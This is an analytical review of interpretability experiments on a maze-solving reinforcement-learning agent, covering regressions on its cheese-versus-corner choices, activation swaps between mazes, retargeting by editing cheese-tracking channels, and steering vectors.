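This procedure replaced the one in Mini and colleagues' first post on the agent, which used four features to predict the agent's choice with 83.3% accuracy, against a floor of 69.1%. The fourth feature was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region, and its coefficient was unexpectedly positive. A reader warned that the signs of coefficients can be misleading when features are correlated, and after the further analysis the team dismissed the fourth feature as a statistical artefact.

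### Does straight-line distance matter?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent's pursuit of the cheese is "perceptually activated" by the cheese being visually close, even after controlling for path distance. An agent that wanted to reach the cheese soon would care about path distance instead, because it can't walk through walls. Turner predicted the effect of visual closeness before the project began, which counts in favour of the conclusion.

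The evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese affects the agent's choice is thin. Removing this distance from the three-feature regression lowers accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, a difference of about seven mazes in a validation set of roughly 1,050. When the team repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing it did not lower accuracy, although their other results held up. They also edited mazes by hand to change one distance at a time, but straight-line distance is harder to isolate this way, and the results for it were mixed. Peli and Alex therefore call their evidence for this effect weak, and Turner in hindsight would not have made it a headline result.

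Removing the path distance to the cheese lowers the regression's accuracy even less, to 81.9%. The main evidence that this distance matters comes from the edited mazes, where lengthening the path to the cheese while holding the straight-line distances fixed reliably made the agent less likely to step towards the cheese. An agent that samples its moves has more chances to stray on a long path, so it would reach distant cheese less often even if distance had no effect on which way it turned. The test rules out this explanation because it looked at the first step from the decision square.

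The team got similar results when they ran the three-feature regression on thirteen other networks from Langosco and colleagues, using about 550 mazes for each. These networks' training regions ranged from 3×3 to 15×15. The coefficients for path distance to the cheese and for straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner were negative in all thirteen. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, exactly zero in three and positive in one.

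The distance between the cheese and the corner has by far the best supported effect on the agent's choice. Removing it from the regression lowers accuracy to 75.9%. In one maze, the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, while in another it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. The relationship is nonlinear, because the agent always gets cheese inside the 5×5 training region and its success falls off unevenly outside it. A regression with one coefficient per distance can only approximate this pattern.

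### Several goals or one utility function

Peli and Alex use these results to argue against a simple picture of the agent, in which it assigns a fixed value $V_{\rm cheese}$ to the cheese and $V_{\rm corner}$ to the corner and discounts both by the time needed to reach them. Let $a$ be the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, $b$ the number of steps to the corner, and $\gamma$ the discount per step. Such an agent prefers the cheese when

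$$V_{\rm cheese}\,\gamma^{a}>V_{\rm corner}\,\gamma^{b}$$

The best predictor in the regression is a straight-line distance, but this condition doesn't include any straight-line distances. So this utility function can't fully explain the agent's choices, even if we ignore the doubtful effect of how close the cheese looks.

However, one result that the team set aside fits the simple picture. Because the mazes have no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, and its length is $a+b$. In a regression that already includes $a$, adding $a+b$ therefore provides the same information as adding $b$. When Peli and Alex added this path length to the three stable features, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, as high as with all six, and its coefficient was positive. With $a$ held fixed, this means that the agent goes for the cheese more often when the corner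 is farther away, as discounting predicts, though Peli and Alex took the positive sign as a reason not to interpret the feature. A commenter on Mini and colleagues' first post made a similar argument about the fourth feature there, expecting a longer walk to the corner to make the cheese more attractive.

This isn't enough to support the simple utility function. When the regression also includes the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region, that distance gets almost all of the weight (1.239 against 0.038), and accuracy rises only to 84.5%. The features are so closely correlated that we can't tell which kind of distance to the corner matters. But distance to the corner probably does affect the choice in some form, so calling the effect a "statistical artefact" seems too dismissive.

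Peli and Alex prefer to describe the agent as having several context-dependent goals. This description comes from shard theory, which holds that reinforcement learning builds up separate influences on behaviour ("shards"), each most active in situations like those in which it led to reward. In training, the agent earned reward by moving towards cheese that was nearby and close to the top right. Shard theory therefore predicts that the cheese should influence the agent less in mazes that differ more from those conditions, which is consistent with the regression results.

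Peli and Alex also sketch a utility function that might predict the agent's choices as well as the regression does. The agent gains value every turn according to how near it is to the corner, gains a fixed amount for being on the cheese's square, discounts the future, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. It therefore loses little value by going to cheese near the corner, whereas going to distant cheese means spending many turns far from the corner. They doubt that this kind of model would survive a careful test but say that it deserves one. We can't settle the matter with the regression until someone fits the utility function to the same runs and compares its accuracy with the regression's 82.4%. Since we can always find some utility function that fits afterwards, a fair test would compare functions simple enough to write down in advance.

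A sharper test would be whether the agent's priorities change as it moves through a single maze. If it prefers the cheese from one square and the corner from another, and no fixed set of values and discounts can reproduce those preferences, then several competing goals would describe the agent better. Data from decision squares can't show this because they include only one choice per maze. Peli and Alex suggest looking at the policy's action probabilities on every square instead.

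Informed readers disagreed about what the network had learned. Before the results came out, TurnTrout (Turner's username) asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to divide their credence between a single learned objective that the network plans over, several contextually activated goals, and something weirder. One reader gave 80% to the single objective. Another gave it 10% and gave 60% to several goals, while a third gave 70% to something weirder.

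Later work gives some support to single scores, though for a different kind of choice. Brown and Young placed each of 108 trained agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first, over 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. They gave each object a single score per agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

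where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. These predictions were right 89.73% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. An agent whose preferences ran in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, could not fit such scores. So these agents do rank objects fairly consistently, even in combinations that training never rewarded.

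But each pair's result is a total over 100 runs, which averages out the objects' positions. An agent could strongly prefer whichever object is nearer the top right and still show a consistent ranking in the totals. The cheese regression instead keeps the object fixed and varies its position. The two findings are compatible, and neither shows whether a single utility function over objects and positions would explain the agent's choices.

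### Is the network too weak to generalise from?

A commenter on Peli and Alex's post objected that the network is too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. The commenter argued that with better training or a different architecture, an agent might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, and "it is trying to get the cheese" would then be the simpler and more accurate description.

Turner replied that the network is capable enough for its task. It gets the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so does a network with a quarter as many channels per layer. Networks that a teammate retrained behaved similarly, and even the agent trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares sometimes goes to the corner. This answers the objection that the network is too small, but it is a weaker reply to a second reader, who blamed the simplicity of the training task.

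The first commenter also predicted that the 15×15 agent would get the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner agreed that this was a good prediction, citing results from Langosco and colleagues. In those results, agents got randomly placed cheese more often as the training region grew, although its location still mattered until the region was quite large. This limits what we can learn from the regression about better agents. If an agent gets the cheese in 97% of mazes, always guessing the cheese is 97% accurate, and context-dependent goals can account for at most the remaining three percentage points.

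The two also compared predictions about DreamerV3, a training method in which the agent learns a model of its environment. The commenter would have bet at even odds that an agent trained this way would get the cheese in over 90% of the test mazes. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by that and very surprised by 99%. They did not report running the experiment, so they did not settle whether stronger agents look more like pure cheese-finders.

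### The policy and its own value estimate

The regression predicts where the agent ends up from measurements of the maze, without using the network's activations. It would therefore give the same results if the cheese-tracking channels had no effect on behaviour. It can show that the agent's choice depends on the position of the cheese, but not which activations are responsible for that dependence.

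The critic's estimate of future reward is one obvious candidate for a single internal measure of what is worth pursuing. If the policy always favoured the move to the square with the highest estimate, we could describe the agent as maximising that estimate. To check, we would run the network on a picture of the mouse in each square it can reach next and see whether the policy's most probable action leads to the square with the highest estimate.

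TurnTrout asked readers to forecast how often the two agree at decision squares in mazes where the cheese can be anywhere, across all squares of those mazes, and in the top-right region of training mazes. For decision squares, one reader gave a 65% chance that they agree at least 95% of the time. Another gave a 15% chance of that, and a 40% chance that they agree at least 25% of the time. Both expected more agreement in the top-right region of training mazes, where they gave 80% and 45% chances of at least 95% agreement.

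TurnTrout promised to answer the forecasting questions in a later retrospective, and Mini and colleagues' first post listed the agreement between policy and value estimate among the results still to be released. According to a reply under that post, the team didn't have answers to every question. Their later paper gives no figure for the agreement, and none seems to have been published since. In CoinRun, the policy took the agent past the wall to which the critic assigned the highest value, so we can't assume that the two agree in the maze.

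Low agreement at decision squares would also be ambiguous. If the critic correctly gives higher values to squares nearer the cheese, its preferred move is always towards the cheese, and the agreement is the share of decision squares where the agent's most probable move is also towards the cheese. To learn whether the critic favours the corner as the policy does, we would need to know whether it gives higher values to squares nearer the cheese or nearer the corner in the mazes where the agent doesn't go to the cheese.

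## Swapping the cheese-tracking activations between mazes

In 2023, Mini and colleagues tested whether the cheese's position affects the agent's choice through the eleven cheese-tracking channels. They ran the network on one maze while replacing these channels' activations with those from another maze.

### Picking channels by eye

The team first looked for channels that changed when they removed the cheese from the picture. Peli noticed that one of them, channel 55, had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. Setting it to zero in dozens of mazes made the agent slightly less inclined to go to the cheese, with no other visible effect. Peli and Alex then inspected all 128 channels in the layer and picked the eleven whose bright spot moved when they moved the cheese.

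They had no written rule for what counted as following the cheese, so someone else might have picked nine channels or fifteen. A channel can follow the cheese in the mazes someone looks at but respond to something else in others. Another channel could carry the cheese's position faintly, or only in combination with other channels, and look like noise on a plot. The method also needs a network whose channels specialise, and *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* did not find specialised channels in a later agent with several targets.

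The position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues that researchers too often assume, without checking, that their method shows something meaningful about the model and that their examples are typical. Picking channels from plots relies on both assumptions, so the eleven channels needed a separate test.

### Two predictions

The hypothesis is that the eleven channels depend only on the cheese's position in the picture, while the other 117 may depend on anything. Write $x$ for the picture, $c(x)$ for the cheese's position in it, $E(x)$ for the activations of the eleven channels, $O(x)$ for those of the other 117, and $F$ for the rest of the network. Then

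$$\pi(\cdot\mid x)=F\big(E(x),\,O(x)\big),\qquad E(x)=f\big(c(x)\big)$$

The swap replaces the eleven channels' activations with those from another picture $x'$, the donor, so that the network computes $F(E(x'),O(x))$. If the hypothesis is right and the cheese is in the same place in both pictures, then $E(x')=E(x)$, and the swap should change nothing. But the swap would also change nothing if the later layers did not use the eleven channels.

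The second prediction, which rules that out, is that the swap should change the agent's choice if the donor's cheese is somewhere else. This also assumes that the later layers use the channels. Mini and colleagues make the stronger prediction that the network will behave as if the cheese were where it is in the donor. The other 117 channels still come from a picture with the cheese in its original place, so the stronger prediction would follow only if those channels did not themselves influence cheese-seeking.

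Even if the strong version were true, the swap wouldn't always change the agent's choice. An agent on its way to the corner will keep going if the donor's cheese is too far away to attract it, and sometimes the donor's cheese lies in the same direction as the original.

### The procedure

The method comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a general procedure for testing claims about how a network computes something. A precise claim implies that some activations are interchangeable. The procedure replaces them with activations from randomly chosen inputs that are equivalent under the claim, making as many replacements at once as the claim allows. It then measures how well the network still performs.

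Resampling uses activations the network produced in another maze, so it keeps each channel's usual range of values and breaks only the connection to the current maze. Setting the channels to zero would be simpler, but zero may be far outside that range, and later layers may depend on the range even if the channel carries no relevant information. This was a problem in *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, which tried zeroing sixteen channels near the end of the same network. Some important channels there never fall to zero, including one that ranges from about 20 to 55, and the post concludes that the test isn't very good.

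For the test across whole mazes, Mini and colleagues took 30 mazes and did the following for each:

1. Run the network with the mouse on every free square and record the action probabilities.
2. Generate a donor maze with a random layout and the cheese at the same position in the picture. Run the network on it and store the activations of the cheese-tracking channels. The walls, the size of the maze and the position of the mouse don't have to match.
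3. Run the network on the original maze again, overwrite the eleven channels with the stored activations, and let the remaining layers compute new action probabilities.
4. Measure the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities on each square, and average it over the maze.
5. Repeat this with the donor's cheese in a random position, which may occasionally be the same one. As a control, do the same with eleven other channels picked at random.

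It is unclear whether all eleven channels take their activations from the same donor maze. The paper's list of steps uses a new donor maze for each channel, but the team's first post describes one donor for all eleven. With separate donors, the channels would signal cheese in up to eleven different places when the position is random. That would probably still weaken the real cheese's influence on the agent, but it would be a poor test of whether the agent goes to the new position.

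Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve behaviour. When a reader suggested adding swaps that should change it, a member of the Redwood Research team replied that these might take the network so far from its normal inputs that even a correct hypothesis would fail. The same problem could arise here, because the eleven channels signal cheese in one place while other channels may still signal it in another, and no maze in training had two pieces of cheese.

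### At decision squares

The other test used the decision squares of 200 mazes. The swap changed the most probable action in 40% of cases when the donor maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. If each maze contributed one swap, those are 80 and 22 mazes, a difference much too large to be chance. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's position and weakly through something else.

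They don't report this test for random channels. If swapping eleven random channels also changed the action in about 11% of cases, then swapping the cheese-tracking channels would be no more disruptive than swapping others when the cheese's position is held fixed. If the usual figure were 2%, the cheese-tracking channels would clearly be carrying something besides the cheese's position that affects the choice.

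The 40% also counts every change of action, whether or not the agent turned towards the donor's cheese. Mini and colleagues show swaps in three mazes of each of several sizes, with the donor's cheese in the top-right or bottom-right corner. The agent tended to go to the top right when the donor's cheese was near there, but in most cases it also went there when the donor's cheese was at the bottom right. An agent that had lost track of the real cheese would do the same, since it goes to the top right by default. The 40% is therefore good evidence that the eleven channels help draw the agent to the real cheese, but weaker evidence that the agent goes wherever the channels signal cheese.

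### Across whole mazes

The averages over all free squares are much less favourable to the hypothesis. The table also includes the team's smaller comparison of channel 55 with channel 52, which they picked at random. The last column shows the change when the cheese is in the same position divided by the change when it is in a random position.

| Channels swapped | Same cheese position | Random cheese position | Share remaining when the position is fixed |
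|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% | 70% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% | 111% |
| Channel 55 | 0.18% | 0.31% | 58% |
| Channel 52 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 100% |

The position of the donor's cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts, but makes little difference for the random channels. The 0.06-point gap for the random channels is in the wrong direction and is presumably noise.

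But the hypothesis also predicts no change when the cheese's position is the same, and the actual change was 0.88%. Holding the position fixed removes only 30% of the change. The other 70% must come from other differences between the two pictures, such as the walls, the size of the maze or the position of the mouse. The 0.88% change is even larger than the 0.60% for random channels, although nobody had claimed that those depend only on the cheese.

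The channels probably carry other information too, because by this layer the network has combined information from a wide area of the picture. A pixel near the middle can affect a 10×10 block of each channel's 16×16 activations, so an activation that responds to the cheese can also respond to walls several squares away. The test swaps all eleven channels together, so it can't show how the extra information is distributed among them, but the result for channel 55 suggests that even this channel, the clearest example, carries some.

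The team's illustrations suggest a sharper contrast than the averages do. In one maze used to present the method, the probabilities changed by 0.2% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.3% when it was elsewhere. That is a ratio of more than six to one, while the ratio of the averages is 1.4 to one. The team noted beside the picture that another swap in the same maze had given a higher figure than 0.2%.

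### The two explanations

Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these averages are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate, and they offer two explanations. The first is that they may have selected channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's actions. This is plausible, because Peli singled out channel 55 partly for its effect on behaviour, and swapping it has three to five times the effect of swapping channel 52. It could explain why the cheese-tracking channels score higher than the random ones when the cheese is in the same place, but not why the change isn't zero. Overwriting a channel with identical values does nothing, however influential the channel is, so this explanation only works if the channels carry something besides the cheese's position.

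The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison, because dividing one change by the other largely cancels out differences in how influential the channels are. The ratio for the cheese-tracking channels is clearly different from the ratio for the random ones, but it is still far from the 0% that the hypothesis predicts.

The second explanation is that averaging over all the open squares can obscure large changes at a few of them. According to *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, every square with two even coordinates is open and every square with two odd coordinates is a wall. A 25×25 maze therefore has 13×13 = 169 squares that are always open. Connecting them without loops takes 168 more, which makes 337 open squares. If a swap completely reverses the agent's decision on one square and changes nothing else, the average moves by only 1/337, or 0.3%.

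In a maze of that size, an average of 1.26% equals completely reversing the decision on about four squares, and 0.88% equals reversing it on about three. Either average could also come from shifting about 1% of the probability on nearly every square, which would rarely change the most probable action. The decision-square test has the opposite bias, because it ignores any shift that leaves the most probable action the same.

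This probably accounts for much of the difference between the two results. The cheese's position matters most where the route to the cheese splits from the agent's other route, while differences in the walls may cause small shifts throughout the maze. The 40% and 11% figures are consistent with this explanation, but Mini and colleagues didn't publish the changes for each square, so we can't check it. The strict form of the hypothesis would still be wrong, because small shifts throughout the maze would show that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position, even if it seldom determines where the agent goes.

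A reader of the team's first post suggested weighting the squares by how often the agent would be on them in the long run, which would reduce the influence of dead ends it never enters. But an agent that misses the cheese tends to settle near the corner, so most of the weight would fall on squares the agent reaches after it has made its choice. Reporting total variation distance at the decision squares, with random channels as a control, would be more informative.

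### What the swaps leave unmeasured

We can turn both results into normalised scores. The score here is the share of behaviour that survives a swap with the cheese in the same place, the floor is the share that survives when the cheese is elsewhere or in a random place, and the ceiling is 100%. At decision squares, this gives

$$\frac{89-60}{100-60}=72.5\%$$

and over all squares it gives 30%. The same hypothesis about the same channels looks mostly right on one measure and mostly wrong on the other.

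Redwood Research calculates a similar percentage for its hypotheses. Its first account of how a small language model continues repeated text recovered 35% of the model's performance, and a refined version recovered 86%. One of the researchers later admitted being confused about what such percentages mean, and thought that explanations with low percentages should count as partially correct at best.

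The 72.5% and 30% figures describe what the eleven channels carry. The other 117 channels keep their original activations in every swap, so the figures don't measure how much of the agent's cheese-seeking runs through the eleven. In the 60% of cases where moving the donor's cheese didn't change the most probable action, the agent may have been heading for the corner anyway, the donor's cheese may have been in the same direction, or other channels may have carried the real cheese's position and kept the agent on course. The percentages don't distinguish between these possibilities.

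A better test would use a donor maze with the same walls and mouse position but the cheese in a different place. Swapping in all 128 channels would then have the same effect as moving the cheese in the original maze, because everything the later layers receive comes through this layer. That effect is the upper limit for swapping only the eleven. Swapping only the other 117 would show whether the eleven alone can keep the agent heading for the original cheese location. Mini and colleagues report neither swap, though their retargeting experiments suggest there are other cheese-seeking circuits.

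Even these tests might not yield a single figure for how much the eleven channels contribute. If the eleven channels and the other 117 can each guide the agent to the cheese on their own, swapping only one group will change little, and the effects of the two swaps will add up to much less than the effect of moving the cheese.

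## Steering the agent to a chosen place

The swaps between mazes left it unclear whether the agent goes wherever the cheese-tracking channels signal cheese. Mini and colleagues tested this more directly by writing a signal into the channels by hand, at a place with no cheese, and checking whether the agent went there. They call this retargeting.

### One activation out of 32,768

Channel 55 is a 16×16 grid of activations, while the maze lies on a 25×25 grid of squares, so each activation covers a patch about one and a half squares wide. To send the agent to a chosen square, the team sets the activation at the matching position to +5.5 and runs the remaining layers. They repeat the edit at every time step because the network has no memory. They don't change the weights or the layer's other 32,767 activations.

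The edit's value of +5.5 is about nine times the value of around 0.6 that real cheese produces in this channel. The team chose +5.5 by trying a range of values on one maze.

In some mazes, the edited agent goes to the marked square instead of the real cheese. In others it ignores the mark, just as the unedited agent sometimes ignores cheese. When the team edited all eleven channels in three randomly generated mazes, the agent didn't respond to the edit in one of them.

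The rest of channel 55 seems to matter little. When the team replaced all its other activations with −0.2, a typical value away from the cheese, the edit worked about as well as before. The agent was slightly less drawn to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement erased the signal there. Among the other ten channels, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seems to work only in certain parts of the maze. Other networks may not use bright spots. In a later agent with several targets, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found regions of strong negative activation at the places of interest.

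### Scoring a path

To measure retargeting, Mini and colleagues use the normalised path probability. Let $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the squares on the unique shortest path from the start to the target, and let $a_i$ be the action that leads from $s_i$ to the next square. Then

$$P_{\rm path}(s_n\mid\pi)=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

The product is the probability that the agent walks to the target without a wrong turn or a pause. Taking the $n$th root gives the geometric mean of the action probabilities, so a square doesn't score badly just because the path to it is long.

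The team removed the cheese from 100 mazes and computed this score for every open square, targeting each in turn. In the 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. Because the cheese was gone, these averages measure how well the edit competes with the agent's usual route towards the corner, not with real cheese.

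The small difference between 0.647 and 0.695 compounds along a path. The table gives invented examples for a path of ten steps.

| Probability of the right action at each step | Normalised path probability | Chance of walking straight to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.647 at all ten | 0.647 | 1.3% |
| 0.695 at all ten | 0.695 | 2.6% |
| 0.90 at all ten | 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 at nine, 0.05 at one fork | 0.73 | 4.6% |

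Adding 0.048 to each step doubles the chance of a direct walk. (The real averages combine paths with very different lengths and probabilities, so we can't convert them into arrival rates this way.)

The last row shows a problem with the normalised path probability. This agent takes the wrong turning at the fork 95% of the time, so it hardly ever reaches the target, yet it scores 0.73 because the other nine moves are nearly forced. An agent that moved forward 73% of the time on every square and otherwise stood still would get the same score, but it would always reach the target eventually. Corridor moves dilute the score just as they dilute action agreement, and pausing and going somewhere else can lower it equally. Steering success, the share of runs in which the agent reaches the chosen square, would be easier to interpret, but Mini and colleagues don't report it.

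### How much of the possible control is this?

The average of 0.695 doesn't measure the edit's effect alone, because the unmodified agent already passes through many squares on its way to the corner, and those squares score well whatever we do to the channels. The natural lower baseline is therefore the unmodified policy's score, and the natural upper baseline is the score the unmodified network gets with real cheese on the target square.

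Mini and colleagues measured the floor and the ceiling but show them only as heatmaps, without averages, so we can't compute the normalised score from their published figures. The score depends heavily on the missing averages. If the floor were 0.60, editing all eleven channels would close 79% of the gap between floor and ceiling with a ceiling of 0.72, but only 27% with a ceiling of 0.95. Their code is public, so someone could rerun the experiment to get both averages.

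The heatmaps show that editing one channel steers the agent to a chosen place better than leaving the policy unmodified, editing eleven channels works better still, and moving the cheese works best. If the network tracked cheese only through these channels, editing them would probably work as well as moving the cheese, so Mini and colleagues infer that they missed some cheese-seeking mechanisms.

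This is probably right, but the gap could also come from the crudeness of the edit. Real cheese produces a cluster of raised activations whose shape and size vary between channels, while the edit puts the same +1.0 at one point in each. The edit might therefore fall short even if the team had found every relevant channel. Swapping in the eleven channels' activations from a picture of the same maze with the cheese on the target square would rule this out. An edit could also, in principle, redirect the agent better than real cheese would, giving a normalised score above 100%, because an artificial signal can be much stronger than a natural one.

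### Squares far from the usual route

Retargeting works best near the path from the start to the top-right corner. The team measured this by setting one activation to +2.3 in each of the seven most effective channels. The average score was about 0.9 for squares on the path, below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away, and around 0.2 at 50 steps.

Part of this decline occurs because squares farther from the agent's usual path to the corner are harder to reach, with or without the edit. The agent already visits squares on that path, but to reach one 25 steps down a side branch, it has to leave the path and keep moving away from it at every further fork. To account for this, the team also divided each edited score by the unmodified policy's score for the same square. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit always helped on average. The ratio was highest, at about 5, for targets near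 the path and shrank farther out.

The most likely reason is that the agent treats the mark as it treats cheese. It pursues real cheese less often when the cheese is far from the corner, and squares far from its usual route are often far from the corner too. If the edit acts like cheese, it should fail in roughly the same places as real cheese, so some of the failures are evidence that the channels do what the team thinks they do. At best, the edit gives us as much control over the agent as moving the cheese would, so we can't use these channels to send it anywhere we like.

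The effect of maze size is less clear. Mini and colleagues found that average scores fall as mazes get larger, but in an earlier 2023 post on steering the same network, Turner had the impression that the agent is harder to retarget in small mazes. Both could be right, because most squares in a small maze are close to the agent's usual route, so scores start high and an edit has less to change.

### Subtracting the cheese

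Instead of marking a place by hand, we can record how the network's activations change when we change the picture, and then apply that change elsewhere. Write $A(m,c,s)$ for all 32,768 activations in the layer when the network receives maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $s$. Let $s_0$ be the starting square and $\varnothing$ mean that there is no cheese. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is at the start:

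$$v_{\rm cheese}=A(m,c,s_0)-A(m,\varnothing,s_0)$$

During a run, the team replaces the activations on every square with

$$A'(m,c,s)=A(m,c,s)+\alpha\,v_{\rm cheese}$$

where $\alpha=-1$ subtracts the vector and $\alpha=+1$ adds it. On the starting square, subtraction is trivial, because it leaves exactly $A(m,\varnothing,s_0)$, the activations for a maze without cheese. On other squares the mouse is elsewhere in the picture and the terms no longer cancel, so it wasn't obvious that the same vector would work for the whole run.

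In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to the turn towards the corner. The probability of turning towards the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. When the team added random numbers of similar size instead, the agent's moves became somewhat incoherent, so not every disturbance of that size has the same effect as subtracting the cheese vector.

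Turner also applied the method to the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He found that it worked for every agent that ever goes out of its way to get cheese, though the results were less clean for the agent trained with cheese in the top-right 14×14 squares.

### Adding the corner

Peli had noticed that the agent is more strongly drawn to the top right when the highest reachable square on that side is closer to the corner of the whole picture. Turner used this to construct a second vector. Let $m'$ be the same maze with a corridor opened to the extreme top-right corner. The top-right vector is

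$$v_{\rm corner}=A(m',c,s_0)-A(m,c,s_0)$$

(The formula in the main text of Mini and colleagues' paper has the mazes the other way round and removes the cheese from one of them. Their appendix subtracts in the order shown here, and Turner specifies that the cheese stays put.)

Adding this vector strongly increased the probability of turning towards the corner at the decision squares of the same 100 mazes. It also changed runs that had puzzled the team. In one of them, the unmodified agent went up and right but settled in a dead end well below the corner, while the agent with the vector added went to the top. Adding half the vector had a minor effect in that maze, and adding five times the vector still sent the agent to the corner. Adding twenty times the vector made the agent much more likely to move down or left on every square.

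The team also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same forward pass, and the agent ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. This surprised them because training had never included such interventions, and the two changes could easily have interfered with each other.

### The reverse operations

Adding the cheese vector doesn't make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make it less likely to go to the corner. Turner found both results puzzling.

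Some of this is because the probabilities have little room to change. If the median probability of turning towards the cheese is already 0.81, then in half of the mazes it can rise by at most 0.19, and the probability of turning towards the corner can fall by at most 0.19. But the agent misses the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes that force a choice, so adding the cheese vector could have made a large difference in many of them. Turner also subtracted the top-right vector in a maze where the agent's usual route runs towards the upper right, and almost nothing changed on any square.

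A control score should state which change it measures. The vectors can make the agent seek cheese less or seek the corner more, but they do not make it seek cheese more or the corner less. Reporting only the two changes that work would make control look nearly complete, and averaging all four would give a middling score that describes none of them. It makes more sense to report each change separately, as a share of what was possible. By that measure, subtracting the cheese vector moved the median 96% of the way from 0.81 to zero, while adding it had almost no effect.

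If the cheese vector set how strongly the agent pursues cheese, we would expect adding more of it to increase cheese-seeking. The asymmetry suggests that the vector works more like a switch that is already on, so subtracting it reduces cheese-seeking but adding more has little effect.

### Does the edit change what the agent wants?

Peli suggested a simple explanation for the switch. Subtracting the vector may signal to the later layers that there is no cheese at a particular place, and adding it may signal that there definitely is. If the network has already detected the cheese, more certainty won't change anything. The main objection to describing these edits as control over the agent's goals is therefore that they may only change where the agent sees cheese, not its tendency to approach it.

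We can test the objection by applying a cheese vector to mazes with cheese in different places. If the vector weakens the agent's desire for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, but if it hides cheese at one place, it should work only there. Mini and colleagues found that a vector from one maze works in another with quite different walls if the cheese is at the same position in the picture, or within about two squares of it. The vector did nothing when the cheese was elsewhere.

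If subtracting the vector hides the cheese, it should have the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. In two of the mazes shown, the action probabilities in the two conditions were nearly identical on every square. In a third they differed, so hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete description of what subtracting the vector does.

In retargeting, a strong signal where there is no cheese redirects the agent, while adding the cheese vector where there is already cheese has no effect. Both results make sense if the later layers use these activations to locate the cheese. The cheese edits therefore fairly clearly favour the objection that they change where the agent detects cheese rather than how strongly it pursues it. The cheese-tracking channels still count as a goal representation, but the team didn't find an edit that strengthens the agent's pursuit of cheese it has already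 detected.

The top-right vector seems more likely to change the agent's goal, because it doesn't correspond to any object the agent could see or fail to see. Mini and colleagues hypothesise that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises this priority. Vectors from one maze often work in others, which suggests they don't depend on the exact layout of the walls. The vector might act through the later channels that *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined, such as channel 121, though neither Turner nor Mini and colleagues report checking this.

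The team obtained the top-right vector by changing the maze's visible walls. Adding it may make the later layers respond as if there were an open corridor at the top right of the picture, and such corridors attract the agent anyway. One of Turner's transfer results supports this reading. When Turner added the vector from a tiny 3×3 maze in a large one, the agent navigated competently to the middle of the large maze, behaviour that Turner calls strange. Small mazes sit in the centre of the picture with solid wall around them, so the top-right corner of a 3×3 maze is near the middle of the picture. The result therefore fits a signal that marks a place in the picture better than a general desire for the corner, which would have taken the agent to the corner of the large maze. This is only one example, and in another transfer the agent seemed to follow a rule more like "go up, then right", so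 the nature of the top-right vector remains uncertain.

A maze with two pieces of cheese would be a better test of the cheese vector. If the agent still pursued one piece as strongly as before after the vector for the other was subtracted, the edit would be hiding the other piece from the agent. If it stopped pursuing either piece, the edit would be weakening its general tendency to seek cheese. Training never included such mazes, so the agent might behave oddly in them even without an edit, and the test would need unedited runs for comparison.

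### Steering a choice between two routes

The cheese vector comes from comparing two pictures. A common alternative is to compare two kinds of behaviour using contrastive activation addition, a standard method for language models. We average the agent's activations over runs that went the way we want, subtract the average over runs that went the other way, and add the difference to the agent's activations. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, July 2026) showed that this method can fail even for a very simple agent.

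A small network was trained to get from a start square to a goal square in a grid with an upper and a lower route. Training didn't reward either route over the other. Several methods were then used to steer the trained network toward one route without changing its weights. COAST filters the activations to resemble those from the desired runs, while K-Steer follows the gradient of a classifier trained to recognise those activations. Retraining the network's weights served as a comparison. The table shows how often the agent took the requested route.

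| Method | Upper route, when requested | Lower route, when requested |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43% | 57% |
| Random vector | 45% | 57% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 41% | 52% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 82% | 83% |
| Retraining the weights | 86% | 92% |

Contrastive activation addition fails because the network has no memory. Its activations at the fork depend only on what the agent observes there, which is the same whether the agent is about to go up or down. The difference in activations between the two kinds of run is therefore exactly zero at the square where the choice happens. Averaging over whole runs does produce a difference, but it comes from squares the agent reaches after choosing, so it reflects the results of the choice, not its cause. The maze agent also has no memory, but the cheese vector avoids the problem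 because the team changes the picture while the mouse stays on the same square.

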